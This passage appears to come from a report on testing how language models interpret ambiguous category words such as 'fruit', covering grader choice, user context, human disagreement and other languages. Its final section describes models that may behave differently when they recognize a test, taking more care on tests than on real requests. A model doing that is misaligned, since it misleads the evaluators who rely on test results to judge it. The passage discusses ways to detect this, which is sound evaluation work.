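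Choosing a grader from another company may not be enough either, because Wu and Xiao's results suggest that models from different developers can wrongly default to the same familiar meaning. It is better to measure the grader's own context shift. The tester shows it the same list, which includes tomatoes, once after the dessert prompt and once after the botany prompt. If the grader gives the list the same mark both times, it can't grade this test.

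The grader also has to see the user's purpose. Malaviya and colleagues added follow-up questions and answers to 1,881 queries to supply missing context, then compared judgments with and without it. With context, agreement between model graders rose by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points and agreement between people by about 3 to 5. In some comparisons, the context reversed which of two models was judged better. The models date from 2024, but even a more capable grader can't judge whether tomatoes belong on a list without knowing whether the list is for dessert or botany.

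Finally, the tester has to allow for disagreement among people when comparing the grader with them. Guerdan and colleagues used five commercial models to grade online comments for toxicity. When they selected a grader the usual way, by checking it against one label per comment, it performed 34 percent worse than the grader they selected by allowing for several reasonable ratings. For avocado on a dessert list, a grader that accepts either answer may be the most accurate, but scoring it against a single majority label would count half of its verdicts as errors.

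### Other languages and communities

Each version of the test needs judgments from people who speak its language and belong to the community it is meant to represent. A tester who translates the prompts can't reuse the original human answers, because categories differ between communities. For example, a list of local birds for a Karam speaker should leave out the cassowary, and a list of fish for a fishing community in Ceará may include whales.

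Translation can also remove the ambiguity. A German speaker can ask for *Obst*, which means fruit in the kitchen sense, or for *Früchte*, which can also mean fruits in the botanical sense. The word itself would then help show which sense is meant, as the opening sentence does in English, so the tester would have to test both words.

Without human answers from each community, a test could reward models for applying American categories everywhere. Malaviya and colleagues found signs that models' default replies suited users in Western, wealthy countries better than users elsewhere, although human and model graders agreed only weakly to moderately about this. A model might therefore show a large context shift when given an everyday-purpose prompt in Portuguese, yet still use the wrong everyday category for Ceará. Testers could detect this error from the distance between the model's answers and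 local people's, but not from the shift alone.

Open lists of category members are a poor basis for comparing languages. In the Italian study by Pedrotti and colleagues, the models gave some valid examples that people hadn't. Low overlap between a model's list and people's lists could therefore mean that the model gets an Italian category wrong or just that it lists different members first.

### Models that recognize a test

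A model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. A prompt that lists apples, rhubarb and tomatoes and asks for the fruit looks a little like an exam question. A model that treats it as one might explain both senses of *fruit*, although it would just write the list for an ordinary user. The test would then overstate the model's rate of needless caveats. It could also understate the over-literal rate if the model takes more care with tests than with real requests.

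Matched prompts partly control for a model's habits, because a habit that affects the dessert and botany prompts equally won't change the difference between them. They don't help if one prompt looks more like a test than the other. The tester can have people rate how realistic each prompt is, then rewrite the least realistic ones and check whether the results change. Placing the request inside a longer task, such as planning a week's meals from a delivery, would also make it look less like a test.

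Some published results may depend on what the models were told about the test. When Bila and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence, they began each session by describing the study, much as they would for human participants. That makes the comparison with people fairer, but the results may not apply to users who never mention a study.

The best check would use real requests, with the users' permission and personal details removed. A tester could rerun requests in which people asked for fruit for a stated purpose, then compare the error rate with the rate on the invented prompts. If a model puts tomatoes in 2 percent of dessert lists on the test but in 15 percent of those for real users, the invented prompts don't represent real requests well, whether or not the model recognized them as tests.
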